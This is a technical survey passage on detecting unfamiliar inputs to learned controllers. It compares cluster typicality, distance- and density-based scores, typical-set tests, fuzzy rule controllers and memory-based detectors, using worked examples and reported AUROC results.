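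Typicality and probability density can rank states in opposite orders. For example, two distant clusters of lander states might have the same number of points, with a standard deviation for all eight readings of 0.1 in the compact cluster and 1 in the broad one. The broad cluster's points fill 10⁸ times the volume, so the density at its centre is lower by a factor of 10⁸. A state five standard deviations from the compact centre then has about 370 times the density of a state exactly at the broad centre. With the Mahalanobis distance and a fuzzifier of 2, however, the first state has a typicality of 0.04 and the second has a typicality of 1.

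Typicality seems a better basis for a warning here, because the centre of the broad cluster may be a routine state. But a broad cluster also gives high typicality to a large region where training data may be sparse.

### What distance results can show about typicality

The smallest Mahalanobis distance and maximum typicality have the same AUROC if they use the same centres and covariances and all clusters share a fuzzifier. An AUROC for plain distance to the nearest centre also applies to typicality with equal scales. If one score takes its clusters from class labels and the other from a clustering algorithm, the AUROC for distance is only indirect evidence about typicality.

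The equivalence between typicality and distance holds for single inputs but not for averages over time. Suppose the scaled squared distances at two steps of one flight are 0 and 100, and those of another flight are 2 and 2. With a fuzzifier of 2, the average typicality is 0.50 for the first flight and 0.33 for the second, so the second looks less familiar. The average squared distances are 50 and 2, which make the first look far less familiar. One extreme reading can dominate an average distance but has a limited effect on average typicality, which is useful when the reading is a harmless glitch but not when it is the only sign of a fault.

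### Clusters with an empty middle

A pendulum that swings steadily traces a closed loop in angle and angular velocity. If the controller was trained only on this motion, a motionless pendulum hanging straight down is unfamiliar, yet it lies at the centre of the loop. A score based on distance from a single centre would therefore classify it as perfectly familiar.

Nearest-neighbour distance avoids this error because it uses individual training points. The score is the distance from the input to its k-th closest training point. *Catalyst* (2026) gives a variant that averages the distances to the k nearest points:

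S(x) = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k

For neural networks, the points are usually representations. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes a common version. It rescales each representation to length 1 and computes the distance from every reference point to its own k-th nearest neighbour. To allow 5% false alarms, it sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of these distances. *Don't Collapse Your Features* uses cosine distance, which depends on the angle between representations. For vectors of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance, so the two give the same ranking.

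*Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) notes that nearest-neighbour distance is related to density. If k of N training points lie within a distance r of an input in D dimensions, the density there is roughly k/(N·c·r^D), where c is the volume of a ball of radius 1. For a given k, a larger r means a lower estimated density.

Kernel density estimation, a more direct method, places a small Gaussian bump on every training point and averages the bumps' heights at the input. The width of the bumps, called the bandwidth, determines how far each point's influence reaches.

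Here are the scores for 100 training points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1. Typicality uses one cluster with η = 1 (the average squared distance from the centre) and a fuzzifier of 2. Nearest-neighbour distance uses k = 1, and the kernel density uses a bandwidth of 0.2 and kernels with a peak height of 1.

| Input | Typicality | Nearest-neighbour distance | Kernel density |
|---|---|---|---|
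| Centre of the circle | 1 | 1 | 0.000004 |
| On the circle | 0.5 | 0.03 at most | 0.08 |
| At radius 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.0000002 |

If every OOD input were at the centre, typicality would have an AUROC of 0, and distance and likelihood would each have an AUROC of 1.

Using more prototypes solves the problem. With four evenly spaced training points as prototypes and equal scales, every point on the circle is within 0.77 of a prototype, while the centre is 1 from each. Maximum typicality then ranks the centre below every point on the circle. If every training point is a prototype with the same scale, maximum typicality gives the same ranking as nearest-neighbour distance with k = 1, and the average of exponential typicalities is a kernel density estimate. Typicality with a moderate number of prototypes is therefore a coarser version of both that needs less computation.

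All of these scores work best when OOD inputs lie away from the training data. *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues, 2025) recommends distance-based methods for anomalies in the extreme tails of the normal data. For rare anomalies hidden among normal points, it instead fits a few Gaussian kernels to the ratio between the density of the inspected data and that of an anomaly-free reference set. The kernels move to regions where the two sets differ. The method needs a collection of inputs, so it is better suited to reviewing recorded flights than to giving a warning at each step.

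### The typical set

Information theory defines typicality differently, and its definition can contradict the cluster version. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but its probability is only about 0.003%. Almost every run of 100 flips has roughly 90 heads, because there are vastly more such sequences.

The typical set contains the sequences whose average negative log-probability is close to its expected value, the entropy. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the entropy is 0.47 bits per flip. A sequence of 100 heads averages only 0.15 bits per flip, so it is too probable to be in the typical set.

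Gaussian samples with many dimensions behave similarly. Suppose a sample has D independent readings, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Its squared distance from the centre is the sum of D squares that average 1 each, so it averages D, with a standard deviation of √(2D). The distance itself is therefore close to √D. The density is highest at the centre, but very little volume lies near it because the volume of a thin shell at radius r grows in proportion to r^(D−1).

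In *Typical Yet Unlikely and Normally Abnormal*, Vowels (2022) cites figures for 100 dimensions, where √D is 10. Just over 84% of samples lie between 9 and 11 from the centre, and about 0.2% lie closer than 8. Vowels also cites a US Air Force study of 4,063 men in which nobody was within 30% of the average on all ten body measurements.

For a Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every direction, the negative log density is a constant plus d²/(2σ²). Since d²/σ² averages D, a sample's deviation from the entropy is

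ε = ½ |d²/σ² − D|

In 100 dimensions with σ = 1, the two notions give these ratings, with η set to the average squared distance of 100 and a fuzzifier of 2:

| Distance from the centre | Cluster typicality | Deviation from the entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 50 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 37.5 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.31 | 62.5 |

About 99% of ordinary samples deviate by less than 20. The centre is therefore the most typical point of the cluster but lies far outside the typical set. These two notions of typicality agree only about inputs that are too far from the centre.

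Such disagreements could matter for a controller with many sensors. If 50 of 100 independent sensors fail and report their average values, the squared distance drops from about 100 to about 50. Cluster typicality rises from 0.50 to 0.67, so the faulty input looks more familiar than a healthy one. But the deviation from the entropy is 25, which is large enough to raise an alarm.

Vowels simulated the extreme case with 1,400 points in 20 dimensions, 15 of them placed very close to the mean. A rule based on the typical set flagged all 15, while a robust version of the Mahalanobis distance flagged none. In two dimensions, the two rules agreed on all but one point.

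With few readings, typicality adds little to distance and likelihood. If all eight of the lander's readings were independent and Gaussian, the log-likelihood of a state exactly at the mean would differ from the average by 4, but about 4% of ordinary states would differ by at least that much. A typicality test that allows 1% false alarms therefore could not flag the state at the mean.

Plain likelihood also works better on such data. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested it on 47 tables of measurements, most with fewer than 100 columns. They used a normalizing flow, a neural network that converts data into Gaussian noise by reversible steps, which lets it compute a density for any input. Its likelihood had an average AUROC of 0.86, the highest of 14 detectors. They attribute the difference from images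 to tables having fewer dimensions and weaker correlations between columns.

### The test of Nalisnick and colleagues

Interest in the typical set grew after likelihood failed to detect OOD images. Kim and colleagues cite a normalizing flow trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. When the OOD inputs were house numbers from the SVHN data set, its likelihood had an AUROC of 0.064, which means that the model assigned a higher likelihood to the house number than to the CIFAR-10 image in about 94% of pairs.

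Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suspected that such images lie outside the model's typical set despite their high density. They proposed a test for a batch of M inputs:

1. Estimate the entropy as the average negative log-likelihood of the training data.
2. Compute the average negative log-likelihood of the batch, and take its absolute difference from the entropy.
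3. Repeat the second step for many random batches of M held-out normal inputs, and set the threshold at the level that 99% of them stay below.
4. Flag the new batch if its difference exceeds the threshold.

These are the shares of out-of-distribution batches that the test flagged. Glow is a normalizing flow, and PixelCNN is a model that predicts an image pixel by pixel.

| Model and training images | OOD images | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
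|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, house numbers | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, clothing | Handwritten digits | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet photographs | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| PixelCNN, clothing | NotMNIST letters | 1% | 1% | 1% |

False alarms stayed at or below 5%. The PixelCNN test failed, and larger batches did not help, because the likelihoods of clothing and letters overlapped almost perfectly. The Glow test detected the same letters in every batch of 25, so the result depends on the model as well as the data.

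A controller running at fifty steps per second receives 25 inputs in half a second. The test assumes these inputs are independent, but consecutive frames tend to deviate in the same direction, so their average varies more than that of 25 random frames. A threshold based on random frames would therefore cause too many false alarms. It would be safer to set the threshold using stretches of consecutive frames from healthy flights.

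### Single inputs

The typicality test is much weaker on a single input than on a batch. *Typicality-based point OOD detection with contrastive learning* (Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry, 2024) explains that individual normal inputs can vary widely, so a large deviation may be ordinary variation. Averaging over a batch reduces this variation.

In 2020, Wang, Dai and colleagues, in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, measured how well likelihood works on single images. One score flags only low likelihoods. The other flags likelihoods far from the median in either direction, which approximates a typical-set test. With pixel-by-pixel models, they obtained these AUROCs:

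| Training images | OOD images | Low likelihood only | Either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Celebrity faces | House numbers | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| Celebrity faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 0.55 |

The two-sided score corrects the worst failures but can lose accuracy where flagging low-likelihood inputs already works. A detector with an AUROC of 0.69 or 0.78 would still raise many false alarms.

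Keshtmand and colleagues tried to restore the advantage of a batch by grouping each test image with its nearest neighbours. They trained a network with contrastive learning, which makes representations similar within a class and different between classes. For each class, they found the main directions in which representations vary. They then measured how far each group member's squared deviation along each direction was from the training average, and added up these differences. The score is the lowest total over all classes.

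They compared this score with nearest-neighbour distance and the Mahalanobis distance on the same representations, using groups of ten. The table shows some of the AUROCs:

| Training images | OOD images | Nearest-neighbour | Mahalanobis | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-100 | Handwritten digits | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
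| Caltech256 | CIFAR-10 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| TinyImageNet | House numbers | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

The group score was best in most of the fifteen comparisons, but in eight of them it was within 0.05 of chance. Performance depended heavily on the representation. The AUROC for CIFAR-100 against house numbers fell from 0.90 to 0.47 with a network trained by ordinary classification.

The neighbours also came from the other test images, not from the training data. When the OOD images were handwritten digits, 99% of their neighbours were OOD too, so the thousands of similar images in the test set helped to detect each one. When a controller receives its first unfamiliar frame, it has no similar frames to compare it with.

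The group score also does not reject inputs at the centre of a cluster, at least if the representations are Gaussian. In each direction, an input at the centre adds 0.5 to the score, while an ordinary input adds 1 on average. The group score is therefore a hybrid of the two notions of typicality.

### One number for many readings

Another objection is that a single number discards too much information. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty* (Osada, Takahashi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the vector (√5, 0, 0, 0, 0). It passes the test because its length is the expected √5, although its first reading is unusually large and the rest are all zero. With 3,072 dimensions, as in a CIFAR-10 image, a vector could pass with one reading 55 standard deviations from its mean. Cluster typicality based on one distance has the same weakness, since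 it cannot distinguish such a vector from an ordinary one of equal length.

Osada and colleagues observed the problem on adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to fool a classifier. A normalizing flow converted each image into a vector, and the test compared the vector's length with √D. For one type of attack, the AUROC was 0.51. When they split the vectors into two parts, they found that the parts' deviations cancelled out.

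Their solution uses the whole vector. They convert an image into a vector and back again and measure the difference from the original. In theory the flow is perfectly reversible, but rounding errors accumulate, especially for images unlike the training data. Before converting back, they also shift the vector by an amount proportional to

((‖z‖ − √D)/√D)²

where ‖z‖ is its length. This penalty increases the reconstruction error of vectors outside the typical set.

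| Average AUROC | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the vector only | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Reconstruction error only | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Reconstruction error with penalty | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The averages cover eleven sets of OOD images for CIFAR-10 and ten for TinyImageNet. The penalty made little difference for CIFAR-10 but was essential for TinyImageNet, where it raised the AUROC for celebrity faces from 0.47 to 0.96. Reconstruction error with the penalty had an AUROC of 0.95 for the attack that had evaded the length test on CIFAR-10.

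### Newer typical-set scores

*LACToS* (2026) applies the typical set to regions within an image. Citing earlier studies, it describes the typical set as more effective than likelihood for whole images, especially in high dimensions. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) reports significant gains with Nalisnick and colleagues' test on single images.

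Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *SCOPED*, applied a related score to data from learned controllers. They use a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from data and thereby learns how steeply the log density changes at each point. Their score T is the squared steepness divided by the curvature of the log density. For a Gaussian,

T = d²/(Dσ²)

so ordinary samples have a T close to 1. This is the same scaled squared distance that appears in cluster typicality when η is the average squared distance. With a fuzzifier of 2, cluster typicality equals 1/(1 + T). It is highest when T is 0, whereas the typical set requires a T near 1.

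Barkley and colleagues trained controllers to make a simulated humanoid stand or walk. They recorded observations, actions, next observations and rewards, and fitted a diffusion model to the records from each task. T stayed close to 1 for the task that the model was fitted to, and was higher and more scattered for the other task. T separated the tasks almost completely, but the records include rewards and the two tasks reward different behaviour, which may have made the tasks easier to tell apart.

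They warn that raw values of T are not comparable across data sets and models, so they estimate the distribution of T on normal data with kernel density estimation and flag values that are rare in that distribution. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds that T need not be 1 for typical samples of non-Gaussian data, although in practice it has a consistent value for in-distribution inputs.

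### Wrong and perfect density models

A typical-set test also depends on the density model, which may assign probability to regions without data. In *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions*, Laine and Tomlin (2020) generated data from 20 well-separated Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions. They fitted five models of the right form, but each used only about 12 of its 20 clusters and stretched some of them across the gaps. Nearly all of the real data lay in each model's typical set, but only about 40% of each model's own samples lay in the typical set of the true distribution. A test using any one of these models would therefore accept many points from the gaps. Laine and Tomlin suggest flagging an input if it is atypical for any of several models, since different models tend to fill different gaps.

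*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that as models assign higher likelihood to in-distribution data, the AUROC first improves and then declines, so a better model does not necessarily give better detection.

Le Lan and Dinh (2021) prove in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even a perfect density model can still fail to detect anomalies, because density depends on how the data are represented. Stretching a region lowers its density, and compressing it raises it. For example, replacing a sensor reading with its percentile among healthy readings loses no information, but it makes the density the same everywhere because all percentiles are equally likely. Neither a likelihood test nor a typical-set test can then single out any input. They also show that, for data with at least two dimensions, a reversible change of representation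 can swap the densities of a normal point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

Distances also depend on the representation, so the choice between raw readings and a network's activations affects cluster typicality. Changing units or applying other linear transformations does not change the Mahalanobis distance to a single cluster, but non-linear transformations, such as converting readings to percentiles, do change it.

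Le Lan and Dinh consider density ratios more promising. A density ratio divides an input's density under normal conditions by its density under a background distribution, and it stays the same under any reversible change of representation. But someone must specify the background distribution, which amounts to guessing what anomalies look like. For the lander, that would mean modelling dead sensors, strong wind and other possible faults in advance.

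## Can a controller built from clusters tell when a state is unfamiliar?

A typicality score usually comes from a monitor separate from the controller. But some controllers choose actions by comparing the current state with clusters or prototypes, so they already compute something close to typicality. The same clusters could supply an action, an explanation for it, and a warning that the state is unfamiliar, but many of these controllers lose the information needed for the warning in the last step of the calculation.

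### How a fuzzy rule controller works

A fuzzy rule controller is a list of IF-THEN rules whose conditions can be partly true. Araballi, Khan and Mohan (2026), in *Distilling Deep Reinforcement Learning into Interpretable Fuzzy Rules*, extracted such rules from a neural network that lands the Lunar Lander craft. They used a continuous-action version of the task, in which the controller sets a main thrust and a side thrust, each between −1 and 1. One of their rules is roughly "if the craft is high, left of the pad and drifting left, set the main thrust to 0.36 and the side thrust to 0.71".

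Their method works as follows:

1. Record 5,000 states and actions from the network's flights, and keep a fifth of them for testing.
2. Group the states with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to its nearest centre. Each cluster becomes the condition of one rule, with a centre c and a spread σ for each reading.
3. For each reading s, compute its match with the centre, exp(−(s − c)²/(2σ²)). Multiply the matches for all eight readings to get the rule's firing strength α, the degree to which the state satisfies the condition.
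4. Fit a linear formula f for the action in each cluster, giving more weight to recorded states with a high firing strength.
5. In a new state, blend the local actions:

a = (α₁f₁ + α₂f₂ + …) / (α₁ + α₂ + …)

Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so a rule's firing strength equals exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance to the centre after dividing each reading by its spread. This is the exponential version of typicality with η = 2. The largest firing strength therefore ranks states in the same order as maximum typicality does with the same clusters and scales.

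### Why dividing by the sum hides an unfamiliar state

The last step divides each firing strength by the sum of them all, so the results always sum to one, like the memberships in fuzzy c-means.

Suppose a controller has two rules that depend only on horizontal position. Their centres are at −0.5 and 0.5, and both spreads are 0.25. The left rule pushes the craft right with a thrust of 0.6, and the right rule pushes it left with a thrust of −0.6.

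| Position | Strength of left rule | Strength of right rule | Share of right rule | Side thrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 83% | −0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.0003 | 1 | 99.97% | −0.60 |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻⁴³ | 2 × 10⁻²² | 100% | −0.60 |

A position of 3, perhaps from a faulty sensor, is ten spreads from the nearer centre. Both rules have almost no firing strength there, yet the controller gives the same thrust as at that centre.

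The shares even become more decisive with distance. The logarithm of the ratio between the two strengths is

[(x + 0.5)² − (x − 0.5)²] / (2 × 0.25²) = 16x

so the right rule's share approaches 100% as x grows. If the local actions are linear formulas, as in Araballi and colleagues' method, the thrust itself can also grow with distance.

*Curse of Dimensionality for TSK Fuzzy Neural Networks* (Cui, Wu and Xu, 2021) points out that these shares are a softmax, the function that classifiers use to turn scores into probabilities. If Z is the logarithm of a rule's firing strength, its share is e^Z divided by the sum of e^Z over all rules. In the paper's example, Z values of −0.1, −0.5 and −0.3 give shares of 40%, 27% and 33%. Z values of −10, −50 and −30 give the first rule almost 100%, although its firing strength is only 0.00005.

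Very small firing strengths can also round to zero on a computer. To prevent this, Cui and colleagues subtract the largest Z from every Z before applying the exponential. This leaves the shares unchanged but removes the logarithm of the largest firing strength, which is the number needed to warn that a state is unfamiliar. A program could save it with almost no extra computation.

*Gradient-Based Neuroplastic Adaptation for Concurrent Optimization of Neuro-Fuzzy Networks* (Hostetter and Chi, 2025) proposes a step that removes even more information. The step subtracts the mean of the Z values and divides by their standard deviation, to amplify small differences between weakly active rules. Values of −1, −2 and −3 then give the same shares as −100, −200 and −300, about 72%, 21% and 6% before the network learns any further rescaling. The largest firing strength is 0.37 for the first set of values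 and 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ for the second.

### Rules that can switch off completely

Araballi and colleagues also tested triangular rules. The match between a reading and a centre falls linearly from 1 at the centre to 0 at a distance of 1.5 spreads, and stays at 0 beyond that. Because a rule's firing strength is the product of these matches, a single reading outside this range reduces it to 0.

With triangular rules in the two-rule example, both strengths are exactly zero at a position of 3. The blending formula then divides zero by zero, so the programmer has to decide what the controller should do, such as raise an alarm.

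But a strength of zero is a crude sign of unfamiliarity. In the same example, both rules also have zero strength between −0.125 and 0.125, where the craft may pass on every flight. Such gaps become more common as the number of readings grows. If the eight readings in a cluster were independent and normally distributed, each would be within 1.5 spreads of the centre 87% of the time, but all eight would be only 32% of the time. The rule would then be off for about two thirds of its own cluster's states, and neighbouring rules might not cover them all.

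Araballi and colleagues recommend triangular rules when people will review the controller, because fewer rules are active at once. For OOD states they suggest Gaussian rules, whose smooth transitions may give more robust actions. They did not test this suggestion, and smooth transitions also hide the problem at a position of 3.

### How well the rules copied a lander policy

To measure fidelity, Araballi and colleagues checked how often each copy's action matched that of the original network:

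| Copy | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| 16 triangular rules | 81.5% |
| 16 Gaussian rules | 81.4% |
| Decision tree with up to 16 leaves | 60.1% |
| Small neural network | 96.8% |
| 8 triangular rules | 95.8% |
| 4 triangular rules | 97.8% |

The tree did worse than the rules because each leaf gives a fixed action, whereas the rules blend linear formulas. Surprisingly, four rules did much better than sixteen. Araballi and colleagues suspect that sixteen clusters split up coherent behaviours or fit noise. The best number of clusters for copying actions may not be the best for detecting unfamiliar states, since a few broad clusters can cover regions without training data.

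The rules are readable enough to check, and some look wrong. Araballi and colleagues interpret a side thrust of 0.71 in one rule and −1.74 in another as pushes to the right, but the two values have opposite signs, and −1.74 is outside the allowed range.

Araballi and colleagues also report coverage, which is each reading's best match with any rule, averaged over all readings and states. Coverage was 0.93 for the triangular rules and 0.97 for the Gaussian ones. They conclude that the copies do not rely on unsafe extrapolation, but coverage was computed on flights by the original network. The study did not measure OOD detection, although coverage could be mistaken for a test of it.

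Coverage would also be a poor OOD score, because different rules can supply the best match for different readings. Suppose one rule has a tilt of 0.5 and an angular velocity of −0.5 at its centre, and another has −0.5 and 0.5, with all spreads at 0.25. Both describe a craft returning to upright. A craft with a tilt of 0.5 and an angular velocity of 0.5 is tipping over, but its coverage is 1, the maximum, because each reading exactly matches one of the rules. Each rule's firing strength for this state is only 0.0003. Coverage also averages over readings, so if there are eight, one absurd value can lower it by at most one eighth.

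Another of their measures is the sum of the squared shares, which equals 1 when a single rule determines the action. They treat a high value as a sign of a clear explanation. In the two-rule example with Gaussian rules, this measure is 0.5 halfway between the centres and 1 at the remote position, so the explanation looks clearest where neither rule applies.

### A default action

Akrour, Tateo and Peters (2020), in *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts*, make a small change that keeps the warning. Their controller has a short list of prototypes, each with its own action. The weight of prototype i in state s is

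wᵢ = cᵢ exp(−τ‖s − sᵢ‖²)

where sᵢ is the prototype, τ controls how fast the weight falls with distance, and cᵢ is a learned cluster weight. Akrour and colleagues add a default action, which is simply zero, and give it a constant weight of 1. The share of prototype i becomes

wᵢ / (w₁ + w₂ + … + 1)

The default action was introduced because dividing by a sum close to zero made the controller too sensitive to small changes. It also shows when a state is unfamiliar, because the prototypes' shares then add up to almost zero. Without the extra 1 in the denominator, the shares would add up to one for every state.

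Here are the results for the two-rule example with τ = 8, which corresponds to the same spread of 0.25:

| Position | Total share, cluster weights of 1 | Total share, cluster weights of 100 | Side thrust, cluster weights of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.99 | −0.59 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.93 | −0.56 |
| 1.5 | 0.0003 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0 |

The total share ranks states by a weighted sum of exponential typicalities, but it doesn't measure familiarity alone because training adjusts the weights to earn rewards. Raising a cluster's weight from 1 to 100 has the same effect as reducing the squared distance to it by 4.6/τ, so a state can look familiar because a nearby cluster's action is useful. The default action is also not necessarily safe, since zero thrust leaves a lander in free fall.

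Akrour and colleagues require every prototype to be a state the robot visited. When they let gradient descent move the prototypes instead, some became impossible poses in which the robot's body intersected itself, and distance from such a pose is a poor guide to familiarity. The same concern applies to the fuzzy controller in *Distilling Deep RL Models Into Interpretable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems* (2022), which learns its centres and spreads by gradient descent and then normalises the firing strengths.

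On seven simulated tasks, the controllers with the most prototypes beat one standard neural-network method on five and another on two. A four-legged robot learned to walk with ten prototypes, although its state has 28 dimensions. Akrour and colleagues suggest using the total share to detect unfamiliar states, but they measured rewards and readability, not how well it detects them.

### Controllers that add rules for unfamiliar states

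Some fuzzy controllers already check for unfamiliar inputs, but they use the result to learn. *Generic Evolving Self-Organizing Neuro-Fuzzy Control of Bio-inspired Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018) describes a drone controller that can add a rule centred on a new input when its existing rules hardly cover that input.

Hostetter and Chi apply a similar check to each reading. At least one fuzzy set, such as "low" or "high", must match the reading to a degree above a threshold ε. If none does, the program creates a new set, either immediately or after collecting several batches of such readings. The delay helps filter out atypical values. Their controllers learned seven scenarios of the video game DOOM and performed significantly worse than ordinary neural networks in only one. The best thresholds were between 0.20 and 0.42.

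Neither method was published with a test of how well it detects OOD inputs. Hostetter and Chi's check has the same weakness as coverage, since each reading can pass on its own even when the combination is new. If such a controller keeps adding rules after training, it can learn to treat a persistent fault as normal, as StreamSoNG can.

### Empirical fuzzy sets

The controller in *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Empirical Fuzzy Sets* (Huang, Angelov and Yin, 2020) uses a measure called typicality. It computes a state's typicality for each cluster with Angelov's data density, then divides each value by the sum over all clusters to get the firing strengths. These firing strengths also don't show whether a state is unfamiliar, but the effect on the action is different. Data density falls slowly with distance, so for clusters of equal spread, the firing strengths become more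 equal when the state is far from all of them.

In the two-rule example, the densities at a position of 3 are 0.005 and 0.010, giving shares of 34% and 66%. At a position of 30, the shares are 48% and 52%. With Gaussian rules, one rule can dominate in a remote state, whereas data density mixes all of them. Huang and colleagues' controller blends one probability distribution per cluster and draws its action from the result, so in a remote state its action would be close to a random choice among all the actions it has learned.

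The densities could warn of unfamiliar states only if the prototypes come from states the controller has visited. One part of the controller estimates how good each action is, using prototypes on a fixed grid covering every possible state and action. A state the controller has never visited can therefore lie exactly on a grid point and have a typicality of 1. The part that learns the policy forms its clusters from visited states. In Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, it formed nine clusters along the best route. The largest of the nine clusters' densities, before normalisation, would measure how familiar a state is.

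Huang and colleagues tested whether the controller could learn four simulated tasks, but not whether it could detect out-of-distribution inputs. *Possibilistic Clustering Enabled Neuro Fuzzy Logic* (Ruprecht, Wu and colleagues, 2020) also uses typicality in a fuzzy network, to identify outliers and make the network more robust to imperfect data.

### Detectors that store training samples

*Interpretable Detection of Distribution Shifts in Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yang, Kaur and colleagues, 2022) reports measurements of detection on learned controllers. The detector compares each new input with stored real training samples, called memories. The controller does not use the memories to choose actions, so they explain only the detector's warnings.

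To choose the memories, the program picks a random training sample, removes all samples within a distance d of it, and repeats until none are left. It then tries swapping memories for other samples and keeps the swaps that reduce the total distance from the training samples to their nearest memories. For images, the distance is based on structural similarity, which compares brightness, contrast and patterns in small windows.

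The score of an input is a kernel density estimate from its k nearest memories:

f(x) = w₁K(d₁) + w₂K(d₂) + … + wₖK(dₖ)

Each memory's weight w is proportional to the number of training samples it represents, and the weights sum to one. The kernel K falls with distance and reaches zero at a fixed radius. The kernel values are not rescaled, so the score drops to zero for inputs far from every memory. If k = 1 and every memory has the same scale, the score ranks inputs within the radius exactly as maximum typicality does. The detector raises an alarm when the score is below a threshold in enough recent frames.

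Yang and colleagues first tested it in CARLA, a driving simulator, on a car with an automatic braking controller trained by reinforcement learning. The training images showed daytime scenes with little rain and a car ahead. The program reduced 4,488 images to 145 memories, or to 36 with a larger d. These are the results when an alarm required five suspicious frames out of the last ten:

| Test drives | Number of drives | Alarms, 145 memories | Alarms, 36 memories |
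|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditions | 26 | 0 | 1 |
| Heavy rain | 74 | 72 | 74 |
| Night | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Fog | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Bicycle ahead | 27 | 27 | 25 |

All 27 drives with a bicycle ended in a crash, and with 145 memories the detector gave a warning before every one. It took about 20 milliseconds to process each frame, and a new frame arrived every 50 milliseconds. The evidence on false alarms is weaker, because zero in 26 drives is consistent with a true rate of up to about 11% of drives. Yang and colleagues also chose the settings by experiment and reported results for some of the best ones, so a new system might do worse.

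In another test, lines painted on the road misled a self-driving controller. With settings chosen for this test, the detector predicted all 69 crashes, on average 5 to 16 frames in advance. Between 7% and 12% of its predictions were false.

The hardest test used real crashes of a small racing car. Its controllers had learned to steer in simulation from 21 LiDAR readings, which measure the distance to the nearest obstacle in different directions. On the real track, reflective walls made some obstacles seem to disappear. Yang and colleagues took the detector's memories from simulated runs, which contained no reflections. At its best setting for predicting crashes, the detector predicted 82% of them, about ten time steps ahead on average. It missed 9% entirely and warned too late for the rest. About 23% of its predictions were false.

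When an input looks familiar, the program gives the nearest memory as its explanation. When an input looks unfamiliar, the program highlights the pixels that differ most from the nearest memory. This correctly marked the cyclist in one image and the painted lines in another. If the differences are scattered over the whole image, the program raises an alarm without highlighting any pixels.

### Cluster paths through a network

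Clusters can also be added to an ordinary neural network after training. In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) run the training data through a network and apply k-means to the activations at several layers. An input's path is the sequence of its nearest clusters at those layers, such as 2→5→1. Inputs that share a path serve as an explanation because they show what the network treats as similar.

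Their OOD detector uses different clusters than these explanations do. It reduces the activations at each layer to six statistics, such as the mean, maximum and variance, and fits a Gaussian mixture model to them. At each layer, it assigns each input to its most likely cluster, or labels it −1 if its likelihood is below a floor set from the training data. The detector flags an input if few or no training inputs had the same path of labels through the layers.

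Kroeger and Bindschaedler tested detection on image classifiers, not controllers. They trained classifiers on faces, house numbers or CIFAR-10 photographs, and tested each on seven sets of out-of-distribution (OOD) images. The average AUROC was 0.97 for all three training sets. A threshold that accepted 95% of in-distribution images as familiar also accepted 6% to 7% of OOD images. The best of three other methods had an AUROC of 0.79 on CIFAR-10 but 0.96 on house numbers, so their method's advantage varied widely.

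Some of these tests were easy, since two of the seven OOD sets were pure noise. A third set came from the same collection of random images that Kroeger and Bindschaedler used to choose the number of clusters.

Ordinary inputs can also take rare paths. In a large image classifier with clusters at four layers, images took 28,712 different paths, and the 1,000 most common paths covered only 47% of the images. In a classifier of hair colour, shifting images by up to 5% of their width and height changed about 19% of the cluster assignments, while accuracy remained at 91%. This sensitivity might give an early warning of trouble, but it could also cause false alarms, because a robot's camera view shifts constantly during normal operation.

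## How well do these scores detect faults in simulated control tasks?

No published study appears to have tested cluster typicality, under that name, on faults in a learned controller. The closest evidence comes from two scores that each rank inputs the same way as a special case of typicality. The Mahalanobis distance from a single mean is equivalent to typicality with one cluster, and kernel density is equivalent to a sum of exponential typicalities with every training point as a prototype. Typicality with a moderate number of clusters lies between these extremes, and its accuracy may also lie between theirs, but this is not guaranteed.

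### Rival signals

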